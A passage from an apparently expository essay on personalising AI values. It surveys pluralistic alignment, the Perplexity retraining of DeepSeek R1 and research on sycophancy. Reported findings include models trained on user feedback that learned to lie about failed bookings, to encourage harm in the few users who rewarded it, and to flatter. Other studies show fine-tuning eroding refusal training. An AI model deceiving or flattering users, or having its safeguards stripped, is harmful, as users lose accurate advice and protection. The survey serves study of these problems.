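Trained this way with β = 1, Ana's model gives her favourite reply 95 per cent of the time, and her average score rises to 7.8. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) and *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) both start from preferences like these, where each type of person has a different reward. The second paper adds that one shared policy may still be better where a common notion of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. For example, Ana, Ben and Chloe can reasonably want different career advice, but they should all get the same answer about which mushrooms are poisonous.

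Learning separate rewards requires separate data for each person or group. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) shows that if each person contributes as little as one choice and nobody records who made it, the choices cannot be sorted into groups to learn what each group wants. Even with labels, few people will make thousands of choices. A common solution, described in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, is to learn a few factors that everyone shares and a handful of coefficients for each person. In the example, the factors might be career, family and savings, and Ana's choices would have to determine only three numbers.

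A company that hosts one model for everybody can tailor it to each customer by storing a short list of numbers for them. Customers would get advice that suits them, but the company would still choose which factors the numbers represent and could change those factors.

Researchers use the term pluralistic alignment for attempts to take account of such disagreement, and *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) names three versions of it. An Overton-pluralistic model sets out the range of reasonable views in one reply, like the list of pros and cons. A steerable model takes on whichever viewpoint someone asks for, which is what an owner normally wants. A distributionally aligned model gives answers that, over many runs, match the spread of opinion in a population. The paper also describes an earlier method that simulates each community with its own language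 model and has another model combine their outputs. It objects that this method assumes each community's model represents the community well, which is hard to test. Advocates of decentralised alignment make much the same assumption about owners and their models.

### Imitating one person

Gwern Branwen's *Guardian Angels* (2026) takes personal alignment further than any of these methods. Branwen, an independent writer and researcher, thinks that the all-purpose chatbot doesn't suit any particular person well and that anyone who gets text into its prompt can hijack it. He proposes training a model to be the digital twin of one person, the "principal". It would learn from the principal's emails, chats and past work until it could predict what they would say and choose. When unsure, it would ask the principal and train on the answer so that it need not ask again. It would keep learning every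 day, with some older general text mixed in to preserve its other skills.

The model must be able to detect when it is unsure. Branwen suggests running several separately trained versions and treating disagreement among them as a sign of doubt. The principal would face many questions at first and later only a few hard ones a day. He thinks a system that never asked questions would be untrustworthy.

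He argues that this is an easier problem than aligning AI in general because the principal can say what they would want in a given situation. The problem then becomes learning from corrections, and there are theorems that bound how many mistakes a learner makes. Nobody has settled what a general AI should value when people disagree, or how its values could stay fixed while it improved itself.

The theorems concern a method called DAgger, and a small calculation shows why it helps. Suppose an AI copies a person through a task of 100 steps, with a 0.1 per cent chance of a mistake at each step. If every mistake were isolated, it would make about 0.1 mistakes per task on average. But a mistake can take the AI into a situation the person never got into, for which it has no examples, so it may keep making mistakes until the end. If it does, the average rises to about 5, because about half the task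 remains, on average, when the first mistake happens. This number grows roughly with the square of the task's length, so a task ten times as long could have nearly a hundred times as many mistakes.

In DAgger, the learner acts and the expert says what they would have done in the situations the learner reached. These answers are added to the training data, and the process repeats. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduced DAgger, building on earlier interactive methods that could keep expected mistakes roughly proportional to the length of the task. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) proves a guarantee for a general version of DAgger. The guarantee holds for any online learning algorithm used to fit the learner, provided the learner can act in the environment and query the expert.

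These results are sound, but they guarantee less than the name "guardian angel" suggests. They measure the AI against the person it imitates, so an AI that faithfully copies a gullible investor meets the standard. They also require an expert who can tell what the right action would have been, which becomes harder as the AI's work gets beyond the principal's understanding. And they limit the number of mistakes but not the damage from each one, so an AI could still wire away the principal's savings on its third day and be corrected only afterwards.

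Branwen accepts that nobody knows how to solve alignment in general and that guardian angels will not solve it. In his view, they need only keep any drift in values small over one human lifetime. He expects them to reach more than 99 per cent autonomy but not 100, and he doubts that a guardian angel could oversee millions of superintelligent AIs working alone. The essay reports no test results. In the summer of 2026 he was exploring a prototype based on about a gigabyte of his own text, including more than a million chat messages, which is far more than most people have. He advises designers to plan for costs of more than $1,000 a month.

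A digital twin is also not allied with its principal "by definition", because some of people's desires are about themselves. If a novelist wants to be the one who writes a great book, a twin with an exact copy of that desire would want to write the book in the novelist's place. To make the twin an ally, the trainer has to copy some preferences and redirect others, and can't tell which from imitation alone.

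The proposal decentralises values much more than machines. Branwen thinks few people want to run their own servers, and expects guardian angels to run on tamper-proof cloud hardware, probably sold by a start-up. He also insists that the AI must be able to say anything its principal would say, however rude or heretical, and that the principal's ethics are not the developer's problem. This would align the AI entirely with its user and give other people no protection from that user.

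### Whether values must be in the weights

Thinking Machines claims that an owner's values "must be encoded in the model weights", not just that training helps. The only source its manifesto cites in that passage is Branwen's essay, which gives reasons and personal experience but no experiment. Branwen's main argument is that a model with frozen weights uses its prompt mostly to find something it has already learned, so no number of examples will help with a person unlike anything in its training. He reports that chatbots still cannot write like him after reading 100,000 tokens of his prose. But he grants that models often use a fact better when it is in the prompt than when they have only trained on it.

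Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) come close to a direct test in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*. They took 152 widely differing profiles from a survey of 959 Americans, who answered a 57-item questionnaire about 19 basic values, such as security, achievement and care for others. They wrote 1,501 requests for advice in which two values conflict, and had Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, answer a held-out set of them on behalf of each person. Another AI rated how strongly each reply expressed each value. The score is the rank correlation between those ratings and the person's own priorities, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

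| Method | Match with the person's values | Logical quality (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 0.131 | 4.00 |
| Prompt with age, gender, politics and ethnicity | 0.133 | 3.95 |
| Prompt with the full value profile | 0.292 | 3.64 |
| Prompt with only the values relevant to the question | 0.372 | 3.81 |
| Fine-tuning alone | 0.377 | 3.70 |
| Fine-tuning and the targeted prompt | 0.522 | 3.41 |

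The fine-tuning used DPO to train one set of low-rank matrices for each value instead of each person, so a new user only had to fill in the questionnaire. On its own, fine-tuning did about as well as a good prompt, which is evidence against the claim that an owner must fine-tune. Combining the two did much better than either alone, so each evidently contributed something the other did not. Both methods had the most trouble with people who put power, status and achievement first, perhaps because the model's default manner is cautious and considerate.

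The effect on readers may be smaller than the correlations suggest. When 51 people rated replies, the targeted prompt raised scores for the intended values by only 0.19 points on a six-point scale. That check did not include the fine-tuned models.

In a larger experiment, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) let users judge the models. It went back to 530 people in 52 countries, part of a group of 1,500 who had rated AI replies two years earlier. The original group had supplied 68,371 ratings, about 46 each. Each returning participant talked to four models without knowing which was which: a standard Llama model, one with a prompt about the person, one fine-tuned on everybody's pooled ratings, and one fine-tuned with a personal component. The personal component was a set of ten trained vectors, placed before the user's text like ten invisible words. Its training loss was a weighted sum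 of two DPO losses, one using the person's own vectors and the other using a generic set, which was also used for people who were not in the training data.

After one reply, people chose the personally fine-tuned model 31.8 per cent of the time, the pooled one 28.5, the standard one 22.0 and the prompted one 17.7. After longer conversations, the personal model scored 5.8 points above the standard model on a 100-point scale, and the prompted model scored 3.6 points below the standard model. The models ranked in the same order in conversations about emotional wellbeing, which the training data did not cover. This suggests that training had changed more than a few memorised answers.

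This result is weaker evidence for changing the weights than it first appears. The prompted model wrote the shortest replies, and people tended to choose longer ones. Once Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the prompted model's disadvantage in choices and rankings was no longer statistically significant, though the personal model kept its lead over the standard one. The personal model beat the pooled model by only 1.5 points, so little of the gain came from training on the individual. Most came from training on a varied group of people, which a central developer could do for everybody. Fine-tuning also made the models more flattering, and people rewarded that, so their ratings are an imperfect guide to whether a model serves them.

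How much an owner gains from training depends heavily on the data. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) tried to steer Llama models towards four sets of cultural values. Neither prompting nor training did much when the candidate replies were ordinary samples. For the "secular-rational" set, the altered models beat the originals in only about 49 to 53 per cent of comparisons. When the candidates were deliberately varied, the 8-billion-parameter model won 70 per cent of comparisons after training with DPO, against 54 per cent with prompting. Variety helps because a model learns nothing about values from pairs in which both replies express the same ones. In *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), reinforcement learning also beat prompting at making a model adopt a given viewpoint, but it needed labelled examples from the same domain,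 and repeating the experiments would take an estimated 1,500 to 2,000 hours of graphics-card time.

So owners with suitable data can usually get further by training than by prompting alone, though a careful prompt achieves a fair part of the same effect and costs almost nothing. None of these experiments set out to test the larger part of the manifesto's claim, that trained-in values hold up better than prompted ones when a user argues against them or an attacker plants contrary instructions. Branwen only speculates that they would. The experiments also used mostly small models, and stronger ones may follow a prompt more deeply.

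### How Perplexity retrained DeepSeek R1

In early 2025 DeepSeek's open-weight model R1 was popular well outside China, but it refused to answer or recited official positions on subjects that the Chinese government censors. This could affect ordinary users. Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship* gives the example of someone asking what an invasion of Taiwan would do to Nvidia's share price. Perplexity, an American AI search company, retrained the model without needing DeepSeek's permission and published the result as R1 1776.

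Perplexity used supervised fine-tuning to remove Chinese censorship from DeepSeek R1. Human experts listed about 300 censored topics, and Perplexity built a classifier to find user prompts about them in several languages. It selected 40,000 prompts without personal information and trained the model on factual answers with the reasoning written out. According to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*, the company did not disclose exactly where those answers came from.

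Perplexity then put more than 1,000 sensitive questions to the models and had people and AI judges check the answers for evasion. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* reports that the original R1 censored around 85 per cent and R1 1776 none. General ability hardly changed. Scores on three of four public benchmarks moved by a few tenths of a percentage point, and the score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition fell from 80.96 to 79.8 per cent. In an independent test, *R1dacted* (2025) found no censorship in R1 1776's answers to any of 10,030 prompts that R1 had censored.

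R1 1776's willingness to answer does not make its answers accurate, however. *R1dacted* also compared 600 of these answers with answers from the original R1, obtained by bypassing its censorship without changing the weights. One AI judge rated the original model's answer more factually accurate 58 per cent of the time, and another did so 62.5 per cent of the time. In one case R1 1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the Tiananmen protests of 1989. The judges only compared pairs of answers, so these percentages are not error rates, but they suggest that the retraining may have taught the model to speak freely on subjects where it was less reliable than it appeared.

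Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, found a different fault in a smaller, 70-billion-weight version of R1 1776. At full precision, the model answered questions on the censored topics. When it was compressed to 8 bits per weight, a routine way of saving memory, it refused to discuss ten groups of politically sensitive topics. Perplexity had tested the uncompressed version but was running a compressed one in its paid service, a problem it had fixed by 8 April 2025. Retraining had evidently hidden the old behaviour without removing it entirely. An owner who tests one version and runs another may therefore not get the values they intended.

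For people who wanted to read about Tiananmen Square, R1 1776 was nevertheless much better aligned than the original. *How LLM Alignment Can Help Counteract Big Tech's Centralization of Power* (Peter, 2025) mentions it as one sign that control over a model's values can change hands. Peter argues that cheap fine-tuning could let groups such as a coalition of doctors run their own models, but acknowledges that the same flexibility lets malicious people repurpose a model. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (Peter and Devlin, 2025) proposes that the people affected should take part in deciding what such models value. Perplexity's users took no part in those decisions; the company chose the topics, the answers and the test, and its interests happened to agree with theirs.

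Perplexity's *R1 1776* page describes tests for censorship and for mathematical and reasoning ability, but none for whether the model still refused dangerous requests. Rager and colleagues searched the compressed 70-billion-weight version for forbidden topics. It still refused requests about weapons, fraud and self-harm, but answered requests about drugs and academic cheating, which DeepSeek's own model of that size refused. The search did not measure how easily someone could obtain harmful help, so it does not show how much of the original safety training survived.

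## Whether pleasing the user serves the user

Even an owner who trains an AI only for their own use has to decide what counts as success. Preference training records what people liked at the moment they chose, and participants in Kirk and colleagues' experiment liked flattery.

Suppose Daniel asks his assistant about his plan to put his pension savings into a café. Praise would please him today. If the assistant instead shows him that he needs 300 customers a day to pay the rent, he may be disappointed, but a year later he would probably be glad it did. He might also understand the risk fully and choose the café anyway, although keeping the savings would leave him better off. An assistant that aims at Daniel's immediate approval praises the plan. One that aims at what he would endorse on reflection shows him the sums and then helps with whatever he decides. One that aims at his welfare may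 keep trying to talk him out of it.

Approval is the easiest of these to measure, since a click is enough. Learning what Daniel would endorse on reflection requires asking him again later, and promoting his welfare requires somebody to decide what is good for him, perhaps against his will. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) favour considered judgement. They argue that people must discover their values for themselves, and that an AI which substitutes its own judgements risks disempowering them, however good its intentions. They define a person as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. In his essay for Meta, Zuckerberg says that an agent should share a person's goals and values, but not whether he means the ones people voice or the ones they would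 hold after thinking it over.

### How approval turns into flattery

Sycophancy is agreement or flattery at the cost of truth, so agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophantic. Training on approval encourages both accurate and sycophantic agreement, because people often like to hear that they are right whether or not they are.

Even a weak preference for agreement can train a model to endorse users' mistakes. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer a reply that goes along with a user's mistake, and 40 per cent prefer one that corrects it. In the Bradley–Terry model, that is a reward gap of about 0.4. If a model starts out endorsing the mistake 10 per cent of the time, training with β = 1 raises this to 14 per cent. Training with β = 0.1, which lets the model move much further from its starting point, raises it to about 86 per cent.

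Asking people which reply they prefer does not inevitably produce flattery, because some groups favour agreeable replies much less than others. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded how agreeable the replies were in three public collections of human choices. In one, built from crowdworkers' choices for Anthropic, the preferred reply was the more agreeable one 35.5 per cent of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9 per cent, with ties making up the rest. The gap was 8.6 percentage points among visitors to the voting site Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, a collection from five countries. Much of this agreement was deserved. But when users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the Chatbot Arena voters still favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while the Community Alignment annotators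 disfavoured it by 2.3.

Owners who can't afford human raters often have another AI grade replies against a written rubric, which can introduce flattery in a different way. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had an AI write rubrics for 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy, and trained a small Llama model on each. The rubric for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". On average, the models agreed inappropriately in 39.9 per cent of test cases, against 36.9 per cent for models trained on the opposite values. The effect is small, and the researchers had picked values likely to produce it. When they chose 20 values at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it. Still, an owner who asks only for a supportive manner may get some flattery too.

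### Singling out the users who reward it

An older experiment shows that training a model on user approval can teach it to deceive users and encourage harmful behaviour when some users reward harmful replies. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took a small Llama model that already had safety training and trained it in repeated rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users wanted to book a ticket but could not see that the booking tool had failed, and the model learned to tell them that the booking had gone through. In conversations resembling therapy, it learned to encourage drug use, theft or violence if the user wanted encouragement.

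Williams and colleagues then made only 2 per cent of the therapy users willing to reward such replies. The model learned to recognise these people from details about them in the conversation, and encouraged their harmful plans while giving everyone else sensible advice, the behaviour that earns the highest total reward. This model scored no differently from the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Mixing in safety examples helped little, even when they made up three-quarters of the data. Having another AI filter out harmful conversations sometimes helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying and instead learned to talk people out of their trips.

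The simulated users were rather crude, so the experiment can't show how often real feedback would have this effect. It does show that a model can treat a small group badly without lowering its average scores. Williams and colleagues expect the problem to get worse if each user has a separately trained model. That is plausible for the 2 per cent, whose personal models would learn from nobody else. The other 98 per cent would do no worse with models of their own, and possibly better. But a company that serves everyone can compare how its model treats different people, which a person with a private model can't do because they see only their own conversations.

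### What flattery does to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than human advisers did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only posts whose writers had been judged by readers to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time. The Decoder describes one case in which someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human answer was that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home, whereas GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

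Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic experiment, 800 participants each discussed a real conflict from their own life with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those who got the flattering version rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale, and 0.49 points less willing to apologise or repair the relationship. They also rated its replies about 9 per cent higher in quality and were 13 per cent more inclined to use it again. Participants often called the flattering chatbot "objective" or "fair".

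These figures compare flattery with disapproval, because there was no neutral chatbot. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in the study's preprint that the other version was told to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some of the difference may therefore come from the critical chatbot making people feel guilty. They also say that the live conversations were deliberately about ambiguous conflicts, so nobody knows how many participants ought to have apologised. The two experiments with invented conflicts avoid this second problem, since readers had judged the person at fault, and flattery had larger effects there.

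*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a flattering chatbot with a neutral one. In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the flattering chatbot did not make them blame the other party more, or consider that party's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one did. In the main experiment, which followed 1,364 people for three weeks, those with the flattering chatbot ended up less satisfied with their real social lives than those with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent as much time with other people. They also became nearly as inclined to take personal problems to the chatbot as to friends and family. The effects are small, but people may keep a personal agent for much longer than three weeks.

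Ibrahim and colleagues let another 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots, one flattering, one neutral and one challenging, and 54.6 per cent wanted to continue with the flattering one. Those who preferred it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who preferred the challenging chatbot more often said that it gave the most objective advice. Many people therefore want to be challenged, but a company that chose one style by majority vote would choose flattery.

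Data from ordinary use support the same conclusion. In 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, Sharma and colleagues found severe potential for distorting a user's view of reality in fewer than one in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got more thumbs-up than average. Some users sent messages the AI had written, approving of them at the time, but later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues note that the high ratings could also mean that some people like to defer, which a person can do without betraying their own values.

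### Whether knowing the user makes it worse

An agent that knows its user well can use that knowledge to the user's benefit or harm. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, tested this by giving 14 models 3,298 invented messages designed to invite undeserved agreement. Adding a paragraph about the supposed user just before the message increased inappropriate agreement in every model, by 6.97 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else had little effect, so the increase apparently depended on the profile matching the user. The effect shrank when a long conversation separated the profile from the message.

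The choice of model mattered more than the profile. Without any personal information, the rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18 to 47.88 per cent across models. The rate averaged 34.2 per cent when the message signalled that the user did not want to be contradicted, compared with 14.0 per cent when the user seemed open to disagreement. *OP-Bench* (2026) describes another kind of sycophancy, specific to agents with stored memory, in which the agent confirms something the user claims to remember but its records don't contain.

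Personalisation alone does not seem to change people much, at least in the short run. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships every day for five days. One group's chatbot knew nothing about them, another's had summaries of earlier conversations, and a third's had a summary of a long survey. The two personalised groups felt no closer to the chatbot than the first group, accepted no more impossible suggestions from it and had no more regrets about what they had shared. Closeness grew over the five days in all three groups. After a pilot, the researchers had also instructed the chatbots not to heighten users' emotions. A company that wanted more engagement could leave such instructions out.

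### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a sycophantic update to GPT-4o to all ChatGPT users, about 500 million people a week by its own count. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down, among other changes. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that might have confirmed this, and it relied on the users' feedback instead. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company's first explanation, said that OpenAI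 had focused too much on short-term feedback.

By Sunday OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A single mistake reached every user within two days, and the company reversed it for all of them within about five days of the first release.

Independent owners with their own copies could have declined the update or tried it on a few people first, but, as with Grok's faults, no company could have reversed it for everyone at once. The owners' mistakes might still have been correlated. A thousand owners who each trained on thumbs-up ratings would have had the same incentive as OpenAI, and most would have lacked expert testers like those OpenAI overruled.

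### What adoption by billions would show

Zuckerberg argues that people won't adopt agents they don't trust with sensitive tasks, and won't trust agents that act against their interests. He infers that if billions of people are "using and scrutinizing" personal agents, developers will have solved alignment to individuals' interests. Later he says that this is true "by definition".

If people let an agent handle their money and messages for years, it probably does not steal from them or send insulting messages to their relatives. But the argument depends on people distrusting any agent that acts against their interests, and they will do so only if they notice the behaviour and object to it. They might not notice that an agent always picked hotels that paid its maker a commission, and they would notice an agent's flattery every day but enjoy it.

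Suppose that, before we know how popular an agent is, it is equally likely to be loyal, flattering or openly disloyal. Suppose also that people adopt loyal and flattering agents 80 per cent of the time and openly disloyal ones 5 per cent of the time. If an agent turns out to be popular, the chance that it is openly disloyal falls from a third to 3 per cent, but it is still as likely to be flattering as loyal. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people said they would return more readily to flatterers. If they do, a popular agent is slightly more likely to be flattering than loyal.

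Brandtzaeg (2026), in *No Zuckerberg, The Future is Not Just For Individuals*, recalls a jury's finding that Meta had misled people about the safety of its platforms and had enabled the sexual exploitation of young people. Those platforms had passed the test of mass adoption long before that finding. Brandtzaeg also objects more broadly that helping each individual may not sustain a society.

Zuckerberg's best defence is that he wrote "scrutinizing" as well as "using". Users learn, journalists and rival companies look for faults, and someone eventually finds things like a hotel commission. OpenAI missed the fault in GPT-4o in a small trial, but wider use exposed it within days. Zuckerberg could also ask who should judge what serves people, if not the people themselves. A developer that overrules its users for their own good may be wrong or may be serving itself.

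This defence works best for faults that many users share and can compare, and is weaker for faults that affect only a few people or take a different form for each, as in the experiment by Williams and colleagues. The private mode that Zuckerberg promises would protect people from Meta, but it would also make such faults harder for anyone outside the conversation to find. Cheng and colleagues doubt that market forces alone will correct sycophancy, since users like it. Better evidence than adoption would come from asking people months later whether they stand by what their agents helped them do, and from comparing them with similar people who used a different agent. Daniel's opinion of the advice after a year of running the café would be better evidence than his thumbs-up on the first evening.

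### When the owner is somebody else

Training on approval at least depends on the user's reactions, which may not count at all when an employer, a shop, a school or a parent owns the AI. Branwen complains in *Guardian Angels* that today's chatbots are "deeply misaligned with you, and aligned with their owners", who earn money from subscriptions and advertising. He has large companies in mind, but a small owner's interests can differ just as much from the user's.

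For example, an employee might ask her firm's assistant whether she has to work on Sunday. On a scale from 0 to 10 for how fully the assistant explains her rights, she wants a 9, the developer's default is 7 and the employer prefers 2. If dissatisfaction is the square of the distance, as in the earlier calculation, hers is 4 under the default and 49 once the employer has full control. An owner's control brings the AI closer to the user only if the owner's wishes are nearer to the user's than the developer's default was. This is nearly always true when the owner and user are the same person. For an employee it depends on the employer, and she can't easily take her questions about company rosters to a rival assistant.

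A shop can end up in the same position without meaning to. If the appliance shop's honest proprietor trains the assistant on conversations that ended in a sale, a purchase has the same role in training as a thumbs-up. The assistant may learn to tell customers that any machine they look at is an excellent choice. Sales would rise and customers would leave happy, so the proprietor wouldn't see the problem in the accounts or the reviews.

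A school that owns an AI tutor may serve its pupils better by overriding what they want. Many pupils would rate a tutor highest if it did their homework. If the school trains the tutor to ask questions and withhold the answer, pupils will like it less now but will probably be glad of it later. But a school under pressure over exam results might also train the tutor to drill pupils for the test, which would help the school's ranking more than the pupils.

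Parents have the best claim to decide for someone else, and Sharma and colleagues accept that children appropriately defer to them. Adults sometimes want someone to decide for them too. Branwen's great-aunt had her daughter screen all her calls because she no longer trusted herself to spot telephone scams. But she had chosen her daughter and could presumably have changed her mind. A 15-year-old who is afraid of her father has no such choice if he owns the family's assistant, reads its logs and has trained it to send every family problem back to him. The developer's default version might have given her a helpline number.

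## What ordinary fine-tuning does to safety training

An owner can remove a developer's safety training deliberately, as when a father trains the helpline number out of the family's assistant, but can also lose part of it by accident by fine-tuning a model on harmless material. This is a problem for the argument for spreading AI among many owners, which assumes that people can add their own values to a model without changing the rest of its behaviour.

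### The experiments of 2023

Most later work on the problem cites *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023). The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's hosted service, and Llama-2-7b-Chat, whose weights Meta had published, on three kinds of data. The first was openly harmful examples. The second was examples meant to weaken refusal that contained nothing a content filter would catch. The third came from ordinary public datasets, including Alpaca and Dolly, which contain everyday instructions with answers, and LLaVA-Instruct, which is about images.

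They then gave each model 330 harmful requests in 11 categories that OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies prohibited, and had GPT-4 grade every answer from 1 to 5. The table shows the percentage of answers that got the worst grade before and after training. For the two deliberate kinds of data, it shows the highest rate reached.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful | 1.8 → 91.8 | 0.3 → 80.3 |
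| Covertly aimed at refusal | 0 → 87.3 | 0 → 72.1 |
| Alpaca | 5.5 → 31.8 | 0.3 → 16.1 |
| Dolly | 4.5 → 23.9 | 0.6 → 12.1 |
| LLaVA-Instruct | not tested | 0 → 18.8 |

(The starting rates differ because each data set came with its own system prompt.)

The ordinary data did much less damage than the other two kinds, but an owner using it would have had no reason to expect any. Screening the data would not have helped, since it contained nothing harmful. The fine-tuned models complied more often with requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than with other kinds of harmful request. Larger training steps and smaller batches generally increased the damage.

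The GPT-3.5 result shows that customising a hosted model has the same weakness as customising downloaded weights. But OpenAI can test a customer's model and decline to serve it, whereas nobody has to test a model that an owner trains at home.

### What the 2026 experiments found

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) report the fullest measurements in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned eight open-weight chat models, with 8 to 32 billion weights, on only harmless data to make 138 versions. In 84 of these versions, the share of harmful requests the model answered rose by at least 10 percentage points.

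The effect on refusal depended heavily on the kind of training data. With low-rank fine-tuning on 1,600 examples, Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21 versions trained on it across the seven main models. Dolly weakened it in 18 of 21, and a set of programming instructions in 15 of 21. School maths problems and medical exam questions mostly had little effect, although the maths problems raised the rate of harmful answers in one model, OLMo-2-13B, by 23 to 35 points. When asked how to rob a bank, Llama 3.1 8B refused both before fine-tuning and after training on the maths problems, but began a numbered plan after training on Alpaca.

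Chance also affected the results. When Cao and colleagues repeated a run and changed only the random seed, the rate of harmful answers typically differed by 5 percentage points, and once by 26. Two shops with the same model and data could therefore end up with noticeably different safeguards, so testing one shop's copy would not show whether the other's was safe.

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares low-rank fine-tuning with training all the weights. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that the models answered unsafely after training on Alpaca examples.

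| Model and method | Before | 100 examples | 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, all weights | 6.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, low-rank | 6.2 | 2.4 | 44.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, all weights | 7.3 | 63.6 | 57.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, low-rank | 7.3 | 4.5 | 9.1 |

Training all of Llama's weights damaged its general abilities as well as its safety training. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 68.6 to 55.0 per cent after 100 examples and to 28.0 after 5,000, when guessing would give 25. An owner would probably notice that and discard the model. The low-rank Llama is more worrying because it still scored 65.3 after 5,000 examples, so it would seem to work normally in ordinary use, but it answered nearly half of the harmful requests.

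Not every experiment finds much damage. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained the same Llama model on 1,000 examples from a cleaned version of Alpaca. The average harmfulness of its answers to one standard set of requests rose only from 1.01 to 1.13 on a five-point scale. The papers differ in the version of Alpaca, the training settings and the way they score answers, and none of them isolates which difference matters. The appliance shop's owner, with 500 examples and one graphics card, couldn't predict from these results how fine-tuning would affect the assistant, and would have to test it to find out.

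### The first few words of an answer

One explanation is that safety training mostly changes how a model begins its answers. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured this by comparing an assistant with the base model it came from. They took 330 harmful requests x, each with a harmful answer y, and at each position k in the answer calculated

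D_k = KL(π_aligned(· | x, y_<k) ‖ π_base(· | x, y_<k)).

Given the request and the harmful answer so far, the assistant's predictions for the next token diverged from the base model's. For both Llama 2 and Gemma, the divergence was large over the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards. Once a harmful answer was under way, the assistant continued it much as the base model would.

A base model can also look safe if its answer begins with a refusal. Llama 2's base model gave harmful answers to 68.6 per cent of the requests, but to only 2.1 per cent when its answer already began with "I apologize, but I cannot". This is because a refusal is rarely followed by the requested content.

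The probability of a whole harmful answer is the probability of its compliant opening times the probability of the rest given that opening. Suppose safety training has cut the probability of the opening to 0.001 but left the probability of the rest at 0.9. The probability of the whole answer is then 0.0009, and the model appears very safe. If fine-tuning on cheerful, direct replies raises the probability of a compliant opening to 0.5, the probability of the whole answer rises to 0.45, even though the probability of the rest is still 0.9.

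If this account is right, protecting the openings should also protect refusal. Qi and colleagues tested this by training Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarise conversations. Ordinary training raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5 to 23.4 per cent, but the rate reached only 3.2 per cent when they penalised changes to the first five tokens. The summaries were almost as good with the penalty as without it (50.1 against 51.7 on a standard measure of overlap with human summaries). The result is good evidence for the account because the experiment intervened directly on the openings.

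The account is less useful for predicting which training does damage. The same summaries barely affected Gemma, whose rate went from 1.8 to 2.0 per cent. Training on solutions to maths problems usually leaves refusal intact, even though those solutions don't open with refusals either. Safety training also doesn't have to be shallow. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that presenting the training examples in stages suppressed unsafe text much further into an answer. It raised the average suppression between positions 20 and 100 from 3.3 to 9.0 on the paper's measure.

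### Drifting back towards the original training

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes that models are "elastic", meaning that further training tends to return them to the behaviour they learned from their original text. In its derivation, further training moves a model away from what it learned from each data set by an amount roughly inversely proportional to that data set's size. If the original text was 10,000 times as large as the safety data, further training would move the model about 10,000 times as far from its safety training as from the original text.

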